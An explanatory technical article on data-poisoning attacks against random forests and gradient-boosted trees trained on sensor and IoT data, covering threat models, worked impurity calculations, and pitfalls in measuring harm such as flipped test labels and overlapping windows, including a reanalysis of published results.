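# Data poisoning of random forests and other tree ensembles trained on sensor data

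## How tree ensembles learn from sensor records, and where an attacker can reach them

Data poisoning means corrupting the records a machine-learning model learns from so that the model later makes wrong predictions. An attacker may alter existing records, add new ones or attach wrong labels. The attacker does not need to change the learning program.

Tree ensembles combine many decision trees, each of which is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on measured values. The two main families are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Both work on tables, and engineers usually convert sensor data into tables before training. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) point out in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* that decision trees remain among the most effective models for such data, yet most earlier research on poisoning dealt with other models, including neural networks.

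### From raw readings to a labelled table

A public dataset of phone movements is a convenient example, partly because researchers have since used it for poisoning experiments. In *A Public Domain Dataset for Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones*, Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2013) asked 30 volunteers to wear a phone at the waist while they stood, sat, lay down, and walked on level ground and up and down stairs. The phone's accelerometer and gyroscope measured acceleration and rotation on three axes, 50 times a second.

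A tree cannot directly use a long stream of raw readings like these. The team first filtered out noise above 20 Hz, which removes little of the movement signal because about 99% of the energy of human movement lies below 15 Hz. A second filter separated the steady pull of gravity from the movement of the body. The team then cut the stream into windows of 2.56 seconds, or 128 readings, long enough to hold two steps of even a slow walker. Each window overlaps the one before it by half.

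Each window becomes one row of a table, with a label naming the activity and 561 summary features, such as the mean, the standard deviation, the largest value, the correlation between axes and the energy in particular frequency bands. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), the table has 10,299 rows, and people assigned the labels by hand from video. Data from 70% of the volunteers form the training set of 7,352 windows, and data from the rest form the test set of 2,947.

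This pipeline limits what an attacker can do by tampering with readings. The windows overlap by half, so almost every falsified reading affects two rows, and the attacker controls the 561 features only indirectly, through the filters and formulas. An attacker who edits the finished table can instead write any number into any column, including combinations that no moving body could produce.

A vibration sensor on a pump feeds a model in much the same way, except that the labels may come from a maintenance log rather than a video.

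### Growing one tree

Take eight made-up windows and only two features: how much the acceleration varies within the window, and how far the wearer leans from upright.

| Window | Spread of acceleration (g) | Lean (degrees) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 3 | standing |
| 2 | 0.03 | 6 | standing |
| 3 | 0.05 | 8 | standing |
| 4 | 0.24 | 2 | standing |
| 5 | 0.15 | 5 | walking |
| 6 | 0.21 | 7 | walking |
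| 7 | 0.26 | 9 | walking |
| 8 | 0.31 | 10 | walking |

Window 4 comes from someone who fidgeted while standing.

A split divides records by comparing one feature with a threshold. Records at or below the threshold go left and the others go right. To choose a split, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed the labels are on each side, and the two usual measures appear in scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a page of the manual for a widely used Python library. Write p_k for the share of a group's records that belong to class k. Then

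Gini impurity = Σ p_k (1 − p_k) = 1 − Σ p_k²

Entropy = − Σ p_k log p_k

Both are zero when every record in the group has the same label, and both are largest when the classes are equally common. Gini impurity also has a plain reading: it is the chance that two records picked at random from the group, with replacement, have different labels. For a candidate split the algorithm averages the impurity of the two sides, weighting each by its number of records:

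Impurity of the split = (n_left / n) × H(left) + (n_right / n) × H(right)

where H is whichever measure the user has chosen. The split with the lowest value wins.

Four of the eight windows are labeled standing and four walking, so the Gini impurity starts at 0.5. The test "spread ≤ 0.10" sends three standing windows left, where the impurity is 0, and one standing and four walking windows right, where it is 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32. The weighted average is 3/8 × 0 + 5/8 × 0.32 = 0.20. The test "spread ≤ 0.25" sends four standing and two walking windows left, which gives a worse average of 0.333. No threshold on lean gets below 0.333 either, so "spread ≤ 0.10" becomes the root of the tree.

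Entropy leads to the same choice here. With logarithms to base 2, the whole group has an entropy of 1, and the split at 0.10 lowers the weighted average to 0.451. The difference, 0.549, is the information gain.

The algorithm then repeats the search on each side. The left side is already pure. On the right, "lean ≤ 3.5" separates the fidgeter from the four walkers, which completes the tree. The tree has three end points, called leaves. In each leaf, the predicted probability of a class is its share of the training records that fell there.

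One of these leaves is based only on window 4, so the tree will classify every future window with a large spread and a small lean as "standing" because of that one record and its label. Growing trees until the leaves are pure produces many such leaves, which is one reason wrong labels affect trees. According to scikit-learn's manual, small variations in the data can also produce a completely different tree, and using many trees helps with this.

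### Random forests

A random forest consists of trees grown independently, each from its own bootstrap sample of the training table. To create a sample from n records, the algorithm draws n times at random, putting each record back after the draw. Some records therefore enter the sample several times and others not at all.

The chance that a given record enters is easy to derive. A single draw misses it with probability 1 − 1/n. The draws are independent, so all n of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, and the record gets in with probability

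1 − (1 − 1/n)^n

For the eight windows, this chance is 1 − (7/8)^8, or about 66%. As n grows, (1 − 1/n)^n approaches 1/e, about 0.368, so the chance approaches about 63%. With the 7,352 training windows of the phone dataset, it is already about 63%.

A poisoned record appears an average of once in each tree's sample. When the table is large, about 37% of samples contain no copy of it, another 37% contain one, and 26% contain two or more. Resampling therefore varies which corrupt records a tree receives, but it does not reduce their average share. If an attacker has corrupted a tenth of the table, a tenth of each tree's sample is corrupt on average.

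The second source of randomness is that the algorithm considers only a random subset of the feature columns at each split. For classification, scikit-learn's default subset size is the square root of the number of columns, rounded down, which is 23 for 561 columns. In the toy table, if the root could split only on the lean column, the lowest impurity it could reach would be 0.333, and the resulting tree would be different.

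The forest classifies a new window by combining its trees' predictions. In Leo Breiman's original method, each tree casts one vote and the majority wins; scikit-learn averages the trees' class probabilities instead. With fully grown trees the two rules nearly coincide, since a pure leaf gives a probability of 0 or 1. A forest that predicts a quantity, such as a temperature, averages the trees' outputs. Combining trees helps because errors that differ from tree to tree partly cancel out. A mistake that most of the trees' training samples share, such as a wrong label on a whole activity, remains in the combined prediction.

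### Gradient boosting

Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, each one fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. If F_(m−1)(x) is the model's output for record x after m − 1 trees, the next step is

F_m(x) = F_(m−1)(x) + η h_m(x)

Here h_m is the new tree, and η is the learning rate, a small number such as 0.1 that limits how much each tree changes the prediction. When the model predicts a quantity under squared error, h_m learns the residuals, which are the true values minus the current predictions. With two classes and the usual logarithmic loss, the residual is the label (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability.

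Suppose the model gives a window a 90% probability of walking. If its label is "walking", the residual is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so later trees have little to correct. If an attacker has changed the label to "standing", the residual is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, nine times as large and in the opposite direction. Later trees will fit that residual as if it were a real error.

Boosted trees are usually shallow, while the trees in a forest are deep, so a single poisoned record is less likely to get its own leaf in a boosted tree. But basic boosting trains every tree on all the records, so random sampling never leaves the poisoned one out. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger. Many experiments on poisoned trees use XGBoost or CatBoost, two common implementations that add refinements to basic boosting.

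### Points of access along the data path

In a typical sensor network, devices send readings to gateways, which pool them and pass them to a cloud service for training. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, describes a hypothetical attack on such a network. (IoT, the "internet of things", means everyday and industrial devices with a network connection.) A regulator places chemical sensors around factories and trains a model to learn how emissions affect air quality. The managers of a factory that emits a harmful gas want to keep the model from learning the connection, so they release the gas right beside the sensors on days when they expect very clean air. The sensors work correctly and nobody breaks into a computer, but the training data is still corrupted.

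An attacker can tamper with sensor data at the device, including through its surroundings, or during transmission. An attacker who controls a gateway can alter, delay or repeat the readings of every device behind it, which makes a gateway a more valuable target than a single sensor.

Labelling gives an attacker a third way in, often an easier one. For the phone dataset, people checked the labels against video in a laboratory. Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues (2022), in *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System*, put the risk of an attack in such closed collection at close to zero, but closed collection involves few people. Three well-known datasets of this kind have 30, 51 and 10 participants. The alternative is crowdsensing, where members of the public send in readings from their own phones. A dishonest contributor can then walk about and report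 "standing". This is a label flip, a wrong class on a record whose measured values are genuine.

Labeling rules can also produce wrong labels. If an operator marks all vibration windows from the week before a breakdown as "faulty", one false date in the maintenance log relabels a week of data.

An attacker can also target the database that stores the records before training. Write access to it is more useful to an attacker than access to any sensor, because it allows them to change values and labels together or insert invented rows. Many organisations also train on data from outside repositories, since collecting and labelling their own is slow and expensive. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), treats this practice as one of the main openings for an attack.

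An attacker can poison the data used for a model's first training or for later incremental learning. *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (2023) draws this distinction for malware detectors. It also applies to sensor models, which operators retrain as machines wear and seasons change. Checking the original dataset does not protect against poisoned readings added later, so an attacker gets another chance each time the model is retrained.

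The damage a round of poisoning can do depends on how the operator retrains. If the operator rebuilds the whole forest from all the data, new poison can affect every tree. Users can also add trees to an existing forest in scikit-learn. If an operator has ten trees and adds ten more trained on new readings, poison in those readings can affect only the new trees, which make up half of the vote.

### Poisoning and attacks on a finished model

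Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, while evasion manipulates the input to a finished model. The taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (2025) places poisoning in the training stage and evasion after deployment. For example, a person who shakes a phone to make a fitness app count steps is practising evasion, but shaking it while the developers collect examples of "sitting" poisons the training data. Evasion has to succeed again with each input, whereas the effect of poisoning lasts until someone retrains the model on sound data.

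A backdoor attack requires the attacker to act during both training and prediction. The attacker plants training records that pair a particular pattern, the trigger, with a label of their choice, and later presents inputs with the same trigger to get that label. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. In sensor data, a trigger might be a brief vibration at an unusual frequency.

### What attackers want, know and can change

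An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse overall. Researchers usually measure its success by accuracy loss, the drop in accuracy on the same correctly labelled test records. NIST classes such attacks under availability, because a model that is wrong often enough is unusable. A targeted attack changes the predictions for chosen inputs and leaves the others unchanged. Shahid and colleagues give the example of a system that calls an ambulance when it detects a fall. An attacker might train it to classify a fall caused by a heart attack as ordinary sitting. Because falls are rare, accuracy loss would be small even though the error is serious.

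An attacker may know the training data, the algorithm and its settings (white-box), or almost nothing about them (black-box). Many realistic cases lie in between. For example, a contributor to a crowdsensing project may know which features the developers compute and have similar data of their own, but not see the full training set.

White-box studies are useful because they test the worst case. Calzavara and colleagues assume an attacker who has complete knowledge and may flip up to k labels but cannot change the features. However, an attack may not use all the knowledge a study assumes the attacker has. Shahid and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the algorithm, its settings and part of the training data, but the attack program in their experiment picks one random set of records and gives them random wrong labels, which requires none of that knowledge. Their result is therefore evidence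 about an uninformed attacker more than about an expert.

The remaining limit on an attacker is the number of records they can reach. The poisoning rate is the share of training records that the attacker has changed or added. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, reports that researchers usually assume a rate below 30%. About 21 volunteers supplied the training windows in the phone dataset, so one dishonest volunteer would control nearly 5% of them, and reaching 30% would take six or seven working together. In a crowdsensing project with 10,000 equally active contributors, one person controls 0.01% of the records, and reaching 30% would require 3,000 accomplices, fake accounts or a break-in at the database.

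Baracaldo and colleagues likewise assume that an attacker can compromise only some of the devices, because taking over all of them would take too many resources. That assumption makes it worthwhile to trace where records came from, as some defences do.

Attackers also differ in whether they control the labels. The factory in the air-quality example changes what the sensors measure, but the figures for overall air quality come from elsewhere, so it can choose only when to act. Poisoning without control of the labels is called clean-label poisoning. In the formal model that Baracaldo and colleagues later use, however, the attacker can alter both features and labels.

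### Two kinds of "sensor data", and the missing real case

Papers on poisoning in the internet of things use two kinds of table. The first contains summaries of physical measurements such as acceleration, temperature or gas concentration. The second contains summaries of network traffic to and from connected devices, including how long a connection lasted, how many packets it carried and which port it used. Each row of traffic data is typically labelled "normal" or as some type of cyberattack. A thermostat can supply both temperature readings for the first kind of table and traffic records for the second.

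Poisoning sensor data differs from poisoning network traffic because physics limits which sensor readings are plausible. A phone's accelerometer reads about 1 g at rest, a room does not warm by 20 degrees in a second, and neighbouring sensors tend to give similar readings. Falsified readings that break these patterns may be easy to spot. Network traffic has looser constraints, and an attacker can generate as much of it as they like from an ordinary computer. The poisoning rate that ruins a traffic classifier is therefore weak evidence of the rate that would ruin a vibration monitor, even if both use the same random forest algorithm.

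The documented attacks on training data come from outside sensing. Cinà and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive language from its users, along with similar chatbots in China and Korea, search-engine auto-completion and Google's image search. None of their cases involves a sensor system. Baracaldo and colleagues also cite Tay, then ask the reader to imagine something similar with sensors.

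Such attacks may have happened without being noticed or reported, since a poisoned model can look like a merely mediocre one and operators have little reason to publicise a failure. In *PhD school*, a short research plan on poisoned sensor data, Petrovic notes that operators of safety-critical systems such as water networks rarely release their records, so researchers often use artificial datasets. These datasets follow the physical laws of the system but may miss much of its real complexity. The evidence on poisoned sensor models therefore comes from experiments in which researchers corrupt part of a dataset, retrain the model and compare the results.

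## Measuring the harm by comparing models before and after poisoning

A fair comparison between a clean and a poisoned model changes the training records and nothing else. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Split the records into a training part and a test part, and set the test part aside.
2. Train the clean model on the original training part.
3. Copy the training part and poison the copy at the chosen rate.
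4. Train the poisoned model on the copy, with the same algorithm and settings.
5. Score both models on the test part, with its original values and labels.
6. Repeat with different random seeds and average the results.

Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) use essentially this method in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*. They separate the test set before any poisoning, leave it unchanged, and run the whole process five times. Their four datasets describe musk molecules, Android malware, spam emails and retinal images, so the study is more useful here for its method than as evidence about sensors.

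Their measure of harm is

Δ = ACC(D̃) − ACC(D)

where D is the original training set, D̃ is the poisoned one, and ACC is the accuracy on the test set of a model trained on the set in brackets. Harm makes Δ negative. Accuracy loss is the same number with the sign reversed: a forest that drops from 94.9% to 91.7% has a Δ of −3.2 points and an accuracy loss of 3.2 points.

The same loss of accuracy is more serious for a model whose clean accuracy was closer to guessing. In the study, the clean forest scored 98.8% on the malware data and 69.9% on the retina data. Both test sets have two classes of nearly equal size, so guessing gets about 50%. A loss of 10 points would remove about half of the retina forest's advantage over guessing, but about a fifth of the malware forest's.

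Anything the pipeline learns from the data should be learned during steps 2 and 4. For example, if the developers fill gaps in a sensor's record with the column average, the poisoned model should use the average of the poisoned column, because a real attacker would shift that average too.

Step 6 matters because the split, the choice of records to poison, and the forest's own resampling all involve chance. The retina test set has only 216 records, so a single changed prediction moves the accuracy by almost half a point. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n records is √(a(1 − a)/n), which is 3.1 points here. The difference between two models' accuracies usually varies less, because both are tested on the same records and only records that exactly one model gets right affect it. Suppose poisoning makes the model wrong on 12 records it used to get right, and right on 8 it used to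 get wrong. Then Δ is −4/216, or −1.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a loss of that size could easily be due to chance.

Repeats help most when each one draws a new split, because any peculiarities in a single set of 216 test records affect the scores of all five forests tested on it. Training the clean model twice with different seeds is also useful, because the difference between the two clean models shows how large a Δ can arise without poison.

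### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose a vibration monitor classifies 1,000 test windows, of which 20 come from a failing pump. The clean model catches 19 of the 20 and the poisoned model catches 4. If nothing else changes, accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points, although the monitor has become nearly useless for detecting pump failure.

Several other measures would reveal this. Recall is the share of a class's records that the model finds, and in this example it falls from 95% to 20% for the failing pump. In cyberattack research, the detection rate is the recall for attacks. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal records that the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged records that are actually abnormal, and the F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Which measure worsens most depends on the direction of the poisoning. Relabelling normal records as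 faults tends to cause false alarms, while relabelling faults as normal tends to cause missed faults.

Accuracy can be misleading even before a model is poisoned. Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, trained a random forest on network traffic with 33 types of attack. On clean data it had an accuracy of 99.29% but an F1 score of only 74.24%. The gap is probably this wide because the F1 score is an average over classes, so rare attacks that the forest classifies poorly count as much as common ones.

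The same study compares four kinds of poisoning. Label flips did the most damage, cutting accuracy by up to 40%, and forests and gradient boosting held up better than logistic regression and neural networks. But Wulnye and colleagues don't state what share of the records they poisoned or whether the test labels stayed clean, so it is hard to estimate harm from their ranking of the models.

For a targeted attack, researchers need to count how often the chosen inputs receive the attacker's label and report that alongside the accuracy on all other inputs. Recall for falls is the first number to check for the fall detector that Shahid and colleagues describe.

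Poisoning may also change the explanations for a model's predictions. Imam (2024), in *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems*, predicted strokes from the clinical records of 5,110 patients rather than from sensor readings. The attack flipped 25 labels so that two-year-olds appeared as stroke patients. Imam describes this as 10% because 25 is a tenth of the number of stroke cases, but it is about 0.5% of all the records.

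The forest's accuracy was 88% before and after poisoning, but its ranking of the features changed. Age stayed the most important feature, while average glucose level displaced body mass index in the forest's own ranking. In the ranking from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features, gender replaced body mass index as the second most important feature. A doctor who relied on these rankings would get a different account of what predicts a stroke and could not detect the change from the accuracy.

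This is suggestive but weak evidence. A forest retrained on clean data with a different random seed might also swap features of similar importance, and Imam reports no such control. The unchanged accuracy is not very reassuring either. Only 173 of the 3,577 test records were strokes, so a program that always answered "no stroke" would have been 95% accurate. The clean forest found only 24% of the strokes.

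The test set also changed between the two measurements. It had 3,577 records both times, but 190 were labelled as strokes after the attack, 17 more than before. The test set holds 70% of the patients, so it would contain about 17 or 18 of the 25 flipped labels if Imam flipped them before splitting the table. The forest's recall for strokes rose slightly, to 27%, perhaps because it had learned to predict strokes in toddlers and those predictions matched the corrupted test labels.

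### When the test labels are flipped too

Flipped test labels can make an undamaged model look damaged. Take a model with two classes and a true accuracy of a, and flip a random share p of the test labels. The model now gets credit in two situations: when it is right and the label is intact, and when it is wrong and the label is wrong in the same way. Its measured accuracy is therefore

m = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = a − p(2a − 1)

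The apparent loss is p(2a − 1), where p is the fraction of labels flipped and a is the model's accuracy. This is exactly p for a perfect model, and 9 percentage points for a model with 95% accuracy and 10% flipped labels. None of it comes from harm to the model, because the formula would give the same result if the training data had never been poisoned.

A related result holds for any number of classes. In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved that when a share ε of the labels used for scoring is wrong, a perfect classifier has an accuracy of 1 − ε, and no classifier can be expected to score higher. The proof assumes that errors depend only on a record's true class and that the correct label remains the most common one within each class.

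Their small worked example shows that such a score is easy to misread, because 75% can belong to a damaged model or a perfect one, depending on which labels the researcher used. The example has eight possible inputs, two classes, and a one-in-four chance that any training label is wrong. With eight training records, a classifier that fits every label scores 100% on the training data and 75% on clean test data. With 32 training records, each input appears several times and the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. The best classifier then scores only 75% on the training labels but 100% on clean test data.

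If the flip rate is known and the flips are random, the formula can be turned round to recover the true accuracy:

a = (m − p) / (1 − 2p)

Two models can therefore still be compared on a test set with flipped labels, as long as the flip rate p is below 50%. The model with the higher true accuracy also has the higher measured accuracy, but the measured gap is 1 − 2p times the true gap. At a flip rate of 30%, a measured difference of 1 percentage point corresponds to a true difference of 2.5 points.

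This holds only for evenly spread flips. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that the best model on the noisy labels is guaranteed to be the best on the clean ones only when the flips are uniform and symmetric. In its example, single decision trees were trained on data with asymmetric errors in 42% of the labels. The tree depth that looked best on equally corrupted validation labels had a clean accuracy 18% below the best available.

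Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about using noisy labels to choose models, and their proof allows for unequal flip rates. But the proof concerns a classifier that scores close to the maximum possible, and a set of candidate trees may not include one.

Keeping the settings the same, as step 4 requires, isolates the effect of the poisoned records. But a real operator might tune the number or depth of the trees on poisoned data, and the harm from a bad choice of settings would add to the harm the experiment measures.

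### A worked example: Dunn and colleagues

Dunn, Moustafa and Turnbull (2020), in *Robustness Evaluations of Sustainable Machine Learning Models against Data Poisoning Attacks*, flipped 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels in two tables of network traffic. They trained a random forest of 150 trees, a gradient boosting model of 100 trees, a neural network and a simple probabilistic classifier called naive Bayes, and kept each model's settings fixed throughout.

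On the ToN-IoT table, which contains traffic from connected devices, every model except naive Bayes had an accuracy above 99% before poisoning. Their accuracies fell to about 95%, 90%, 80% and 70% as the flip rate rose. Dunn and colleagues concluded that the models "are not robust to any level of data poisoning".

These losses follow the flip rate almost exactly, as they would if the models were unharmed and the test labels were flipped. The paper describes the flips as changes to the training data and mentions splitting ToN-IoT into 70% for training and 30% for testing. But the authors validated the models by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. If they ran it on data they had already poisoned, every test part contained flipped labels. They never state that the test labels were clean.

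A model that had copied the flips in its training data would also get about 95%, 90%, 80% and 70% on clean test labels, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. The detection and false-alarm rates can, because they depend on how many records each class has. The following calculation does not appear in the paper.

The table has 461,043 records, of which 300,000 are normal according to *Investigation and rectification of NIDS datasets and standardized feature set derivation* (2022), so the other 161,043 are attacks. If 5% of all labels are flipped at random, 15,000 normal records are labeled "attack" and 8,052 attacks are labeled "normal", while 152,991 attacks keep their correct label. A model that still classifies every record correctly will flag all the real attacks and no normal records. Measured against the flipped labels, its apparent detection rate is 152,991 / 167,991,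 or 91.1%. The 8,052 mislabeled attacks it flags count as false alarms, so its apparent false-alarm rate is 8,052 / 293,052, or 2.7%.

A model that copied the flips at random and faced clean test labels would instead detect 95% of attacks and raise false alarms on 5% of normal records. The reported figures sit close to the first explanation at every rate for which the text gives them:

| Flip rate and measure | Unharmed model, flipped test labels | Model that copies the flips, clean test labels | Reported by Dunn and colleagues |
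|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, detection | 91.1% | 95% | 91.3% (neural network) |
| 5%, false alarms | 2.7% | 5% | 2.8% (neural network) |
| 20%, detection | 68.2% | 80% | 68.3% (boosting) |
| 30%, detection | 55.6% | 70% | 56.5% (random forest) |
| 30%, false alarms | 18.7% | 30% | 20.2% (random forest) |

There is a second check that needs no assumption about how well the model works. Write s for the share of scored records labelled "attack", d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. By definition,

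Precision = ds / (ds + f(1 − s))

For the forest at a flip rate of 30%, the paper gives a precision of 68.7%, a detection rate of 56.5% and a false-alarm rate of 20.2%. Together, these figures imply that 44.0% of the records used to score the forest were labelled "attack". Attacks make up 34.9% of the records in the original table, and randomly flipping 30% of the labels would raise the share labelled "attack" to 44.0%.

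The second table, UNSW-NB15, gives nearly the same result. *A hybrid machine learning method* lists 119,341 and 56,000 records for the two classes in its training part, and Dunn and colleagues' results on clean data imply that attacks are the larger class. Attacks would then make up 68.1% of the original table, and flipping 30% of the labels would lower the share labelled "attack" to 57.2%. The neural network's reported figures at that rate imply a share of 57.0%.

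This agreement is hard to explain unless the labels used for scoring included the flipped ones. If they did, the correction formula gives a better estimate of the damage. The forest's measured accuracy of 69.5% at a flip rate of 30% corresponds to a true accuracy of (0.695 − 0.3) / 0.4, or about 98.8%. The forest would then have lost only around 1 point of accuracy, not 30. Naive Bayes would still have broken down at the same flip rate, since its measured accuracy of 51.2% corresponds to a true accuracy of only 53%.

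An accuracy loss of 1 point is plausible for a large table with easily separated classes, but it does not show that a small table of sensor readings would be equally safe. The reported fall from over 99% to 70% should not serve as evidence that forests are fragile, either. Anisetti and colleagues, who kept their test labels clean, found losses of 2 to 4 points at a flip rate of 10% on three of their tables, compared with the loss of about 10 points expected from the Dunn figures.

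### Cross-validation and out-of-bag error

Cross-validation is safe in a poisoning experiment if the researcher keeps a copy of the original labels. In each round of ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher poisons only the nine parts used for training and scores the model on the tenth part with its original values and labels. Poisoning the whole table before running a standard cross-validation routine is a mistake, because the routine will then score the model against false labels as well as true ones.

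The out-of-bag error, a measure built into random forests, has the same problem. Each tree's bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the records, so in a forest of 150 trees, about 55 are trained without a given record. The out-of-bag error is the error rate when only those trees vote on each record. Developers like it because it needs no separate test set, but it compares the votes with the recorded labels. If an attacker flips 10% of the labels and the votes still give the true label for every record, the out-of-bag error will be 10%.

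For an operator who suspects poisoning, this sensitivity is useful. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) describes how to estimate the share of wrong labels from a network's accuracy in cross-validation on the noisy data. The approach relies on networks that reproduce the errors in their training labels. With two classes, such a network agrees with a noisy test label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

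(1 − p)² + p²

A forest could fall anywhere between this behaviour and ignoring the flips altogether. Suppose an operator expects nearly perfect accuracy and sees an out-of-bag accuracy of 80%. If the forest ignores random flips, the flip rate is about 20%. If it copies them, a flip rate of about 11% would produce the same accuracy. The operator can tell that something is wrong but can't determine the exact flip rate from this accuracy alone.

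Out-of-bag error is much less useful against an attacker who relabels records consistently. If the attacker changes the label of every fall in the training table to "sitting", the trees trained without a particular fall will still have been trained on similar ones labelled "sitting". Their votes will match the false label, and the out-of-bag error will stay low. Cross-validation on the poisoned table would miss the attack for the same reason. Contaminated test labels can therefore hide real harm as well as create the appearance of harm.

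The remedy in the field is a small test set from a source the attacker could not reach, such as windows of sensor data that an engineer has labelled by hand. According to a bound that Chen and colleagues use, accuracy measured on 1,000 independent test records has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the true accuracy by more than 4.8 points. A test set of that size is enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but not a loss of 1 or 2 points.

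### Overlapping windows and shared volunteers

Clean test labels are not enough if the test records are near-copies of training records, which easily happens when windows are cut from a continuous stream. *Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (2026), a paper on protecting connected medical devices, uses windows of 40 records, each starting 3 records after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share 37 records. The split into training, validation and test parts is stratified, meaning that it preserves the mix of classes. Each window can overlap up to 26 others, so unless the developers deliberately keep neighbours together, a random split of this kind will leave almost every test window overlapping heavily with a training window.

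Putting neighbouring windows in both the training and test sets usually inflates the clean model's accuracy, because deep trees can match a test window to its near-duplicate in the training set. The effect on the measured harm is harder to predict. If the attacker has flipped the label of the nearest training window, the test window may land in the same leaf and get the false label. If several other neighbours have kept their true labels, they may outvote the false one. In either case the experiment measures how poison spreads among near-duplicates, whereas a deployed model will classify windows recorded weeks later.

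Out-of-bag error has the same weakness. The phone dataset's windows overlap by half, and a tree that did not draw a given window still had about a 63% chance of drawing each neighbour and about an 86% chance (1 − 0.37²) of drawing at least one of the two. Most of the trees for which a window is out-of-bag were therefore trained on part of it.

The solution is to split the data by time, with a gap of at least one window between the two parts, or by machine or person, as in the phone dataset.

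Splitting by person also changes what the experiment measures. Suppose one volunteer walks about while reporting "standing". The forest may learn that this person's gait means standing. The harm will look large if the test set includes correctly labelled windows from the same volunteer, but may look small if it includes only other people. Testing on other people gives a better estimate of the danger to other users of a fitness app. Including the same source in the test set is more relevant when a model serves a fixed set of machines and the attacker has tampered with one of them, because the model will keep receiving that machine's readings.

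### What a poisoning rate counts, and when it is too high

The Imam study shows that "10%" can refer to a single class rather than the whole table. *FortiNIDS* (Alajaji, 2025) is another example. It uses 37,000 records of network traffic, 12,000 of them harmless and 25,000 from attacks that flood a target with traffic. One poisoning attack in the study labels 30% of the harmless records "malicious". If the training part has the same mix of classes as the whole sample, this changes 2,880 of 29,600 training records, or just under 10%. That is about a third as many changes as flipping 30% of all labels.

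The study's other attack is at the opposite extreme. Alajaji added random noise and shifts to the values in half of the training records, along with "up to 90% label flips", and calls this a worst-case stress test that may exceed what is typical in practice. If the 90% applies to the perturbed half, as many as 45% of all training labels were false. With two classes and random flips, labels carry no information about the true class at a rate of 50%, and above that the false labels outnumber the true ones. Almost any algorithm ought to fail at such rates, so we would learn little about trees from a failure.

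Yet the tree ensembles still classified most records correctly. In the first set of results, the random forest's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 91.7%, and gradient boosting's fell from 97.8% to 91.7%. The noise and shifts may have moved many of the falsely labelled records away from the genuine ones, so that the trees could put them in separate leaves that few test records reach. An attacker who flipped the same number of labels but left the values alone might do more damage. The experiment changed both labels and values at once, so it cannot show which change mattered.

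The paper gives two different results for the same attack on the forest. In the first, accuracy falls from 96.0% to 91.7%, a loss of 4.3 points. In a later part of the paper, it falls from 99.47% to 90.59%, a loss of 8.9 points. It is therefore unclear how reliable these figures are as evidence that the forest is robust.

The results for the 30% relabelling are harder to reconcile. In one place, Alajaji reports that it reduced the forest's accuracy to 91.83% and raised its false-alarm rate above 20%. These figures are consistent, since about a third of the test records are harmless. Elsewhere, Alajaji gives the forest's false-alarm rate under the same attack as 71.8%. With that share of harmless records, a rate this high would by itself keep accuracy below 77%, so the two sets of figures cannot describe the same forest on the same test records.

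## Random label flips

In a random label-flip attack, the attacker picks training records at random and gives each one a wrong class. The attacker needs no knowledge of the data or the model. Careless labelling has the same effect on the training data, which is why much of the relevant research is about "label noise" and never mentions an attacker.

Forests usually lose only a few percentage points of accuracy when 10% of the labels are wrong. Beyond that, the losses grow faster than the flip rate, so a forest that performs well at 10% can be badly damaged at 35%. Both effects result from how the trees choose splits and how the forest counts their votes.

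### Why the best split usually stays the best

Take two classes, walking and standing, and let q be the share of walking records in a group. If the attacker flips each label with probability p, a walking record keeps its label with probability 1 − p, and a standing record gains the label "walking" with probability p. On average, the share labelled "walking" becomes

q′ = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = p + (1 − 2p)q

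Flips therefore pull every group towards an even mix of labels. At a flip rate of 20%, "walking" makes up 80% of the labels in a group of only walkers and 20% in a group with no walkers.

The Gini gain of a split is the amount by which it lowers the average impurity. With two classes, it simplifies to

Gain = 2w(1 − w)(q_L − q_R)²

where w is the share of records that go left, and q_L and q_R are the shares of walking records on the two sides. Flips do not change w, because a split tests the measured values and not the labels. They multiply the difference q_L − q_R by 1 − 2p, so they multiply the gain by (1 − 2p)². This factor is the same for every candidate split, which means that the best split on clean labels is still the best on flipped ones.

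Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, prove this result in the limit of very large samples. In the table of eight windows, the gain was 0.30 for the test "spread ≤ 0.10" and 0.167 for "spread ≤ 0.25". In a large table with the same proportions, flipping 20% of the labels would shrink these gains to 0.108 and 0.060, and flipping 40% would shrink them to 0.012 and 0.007.

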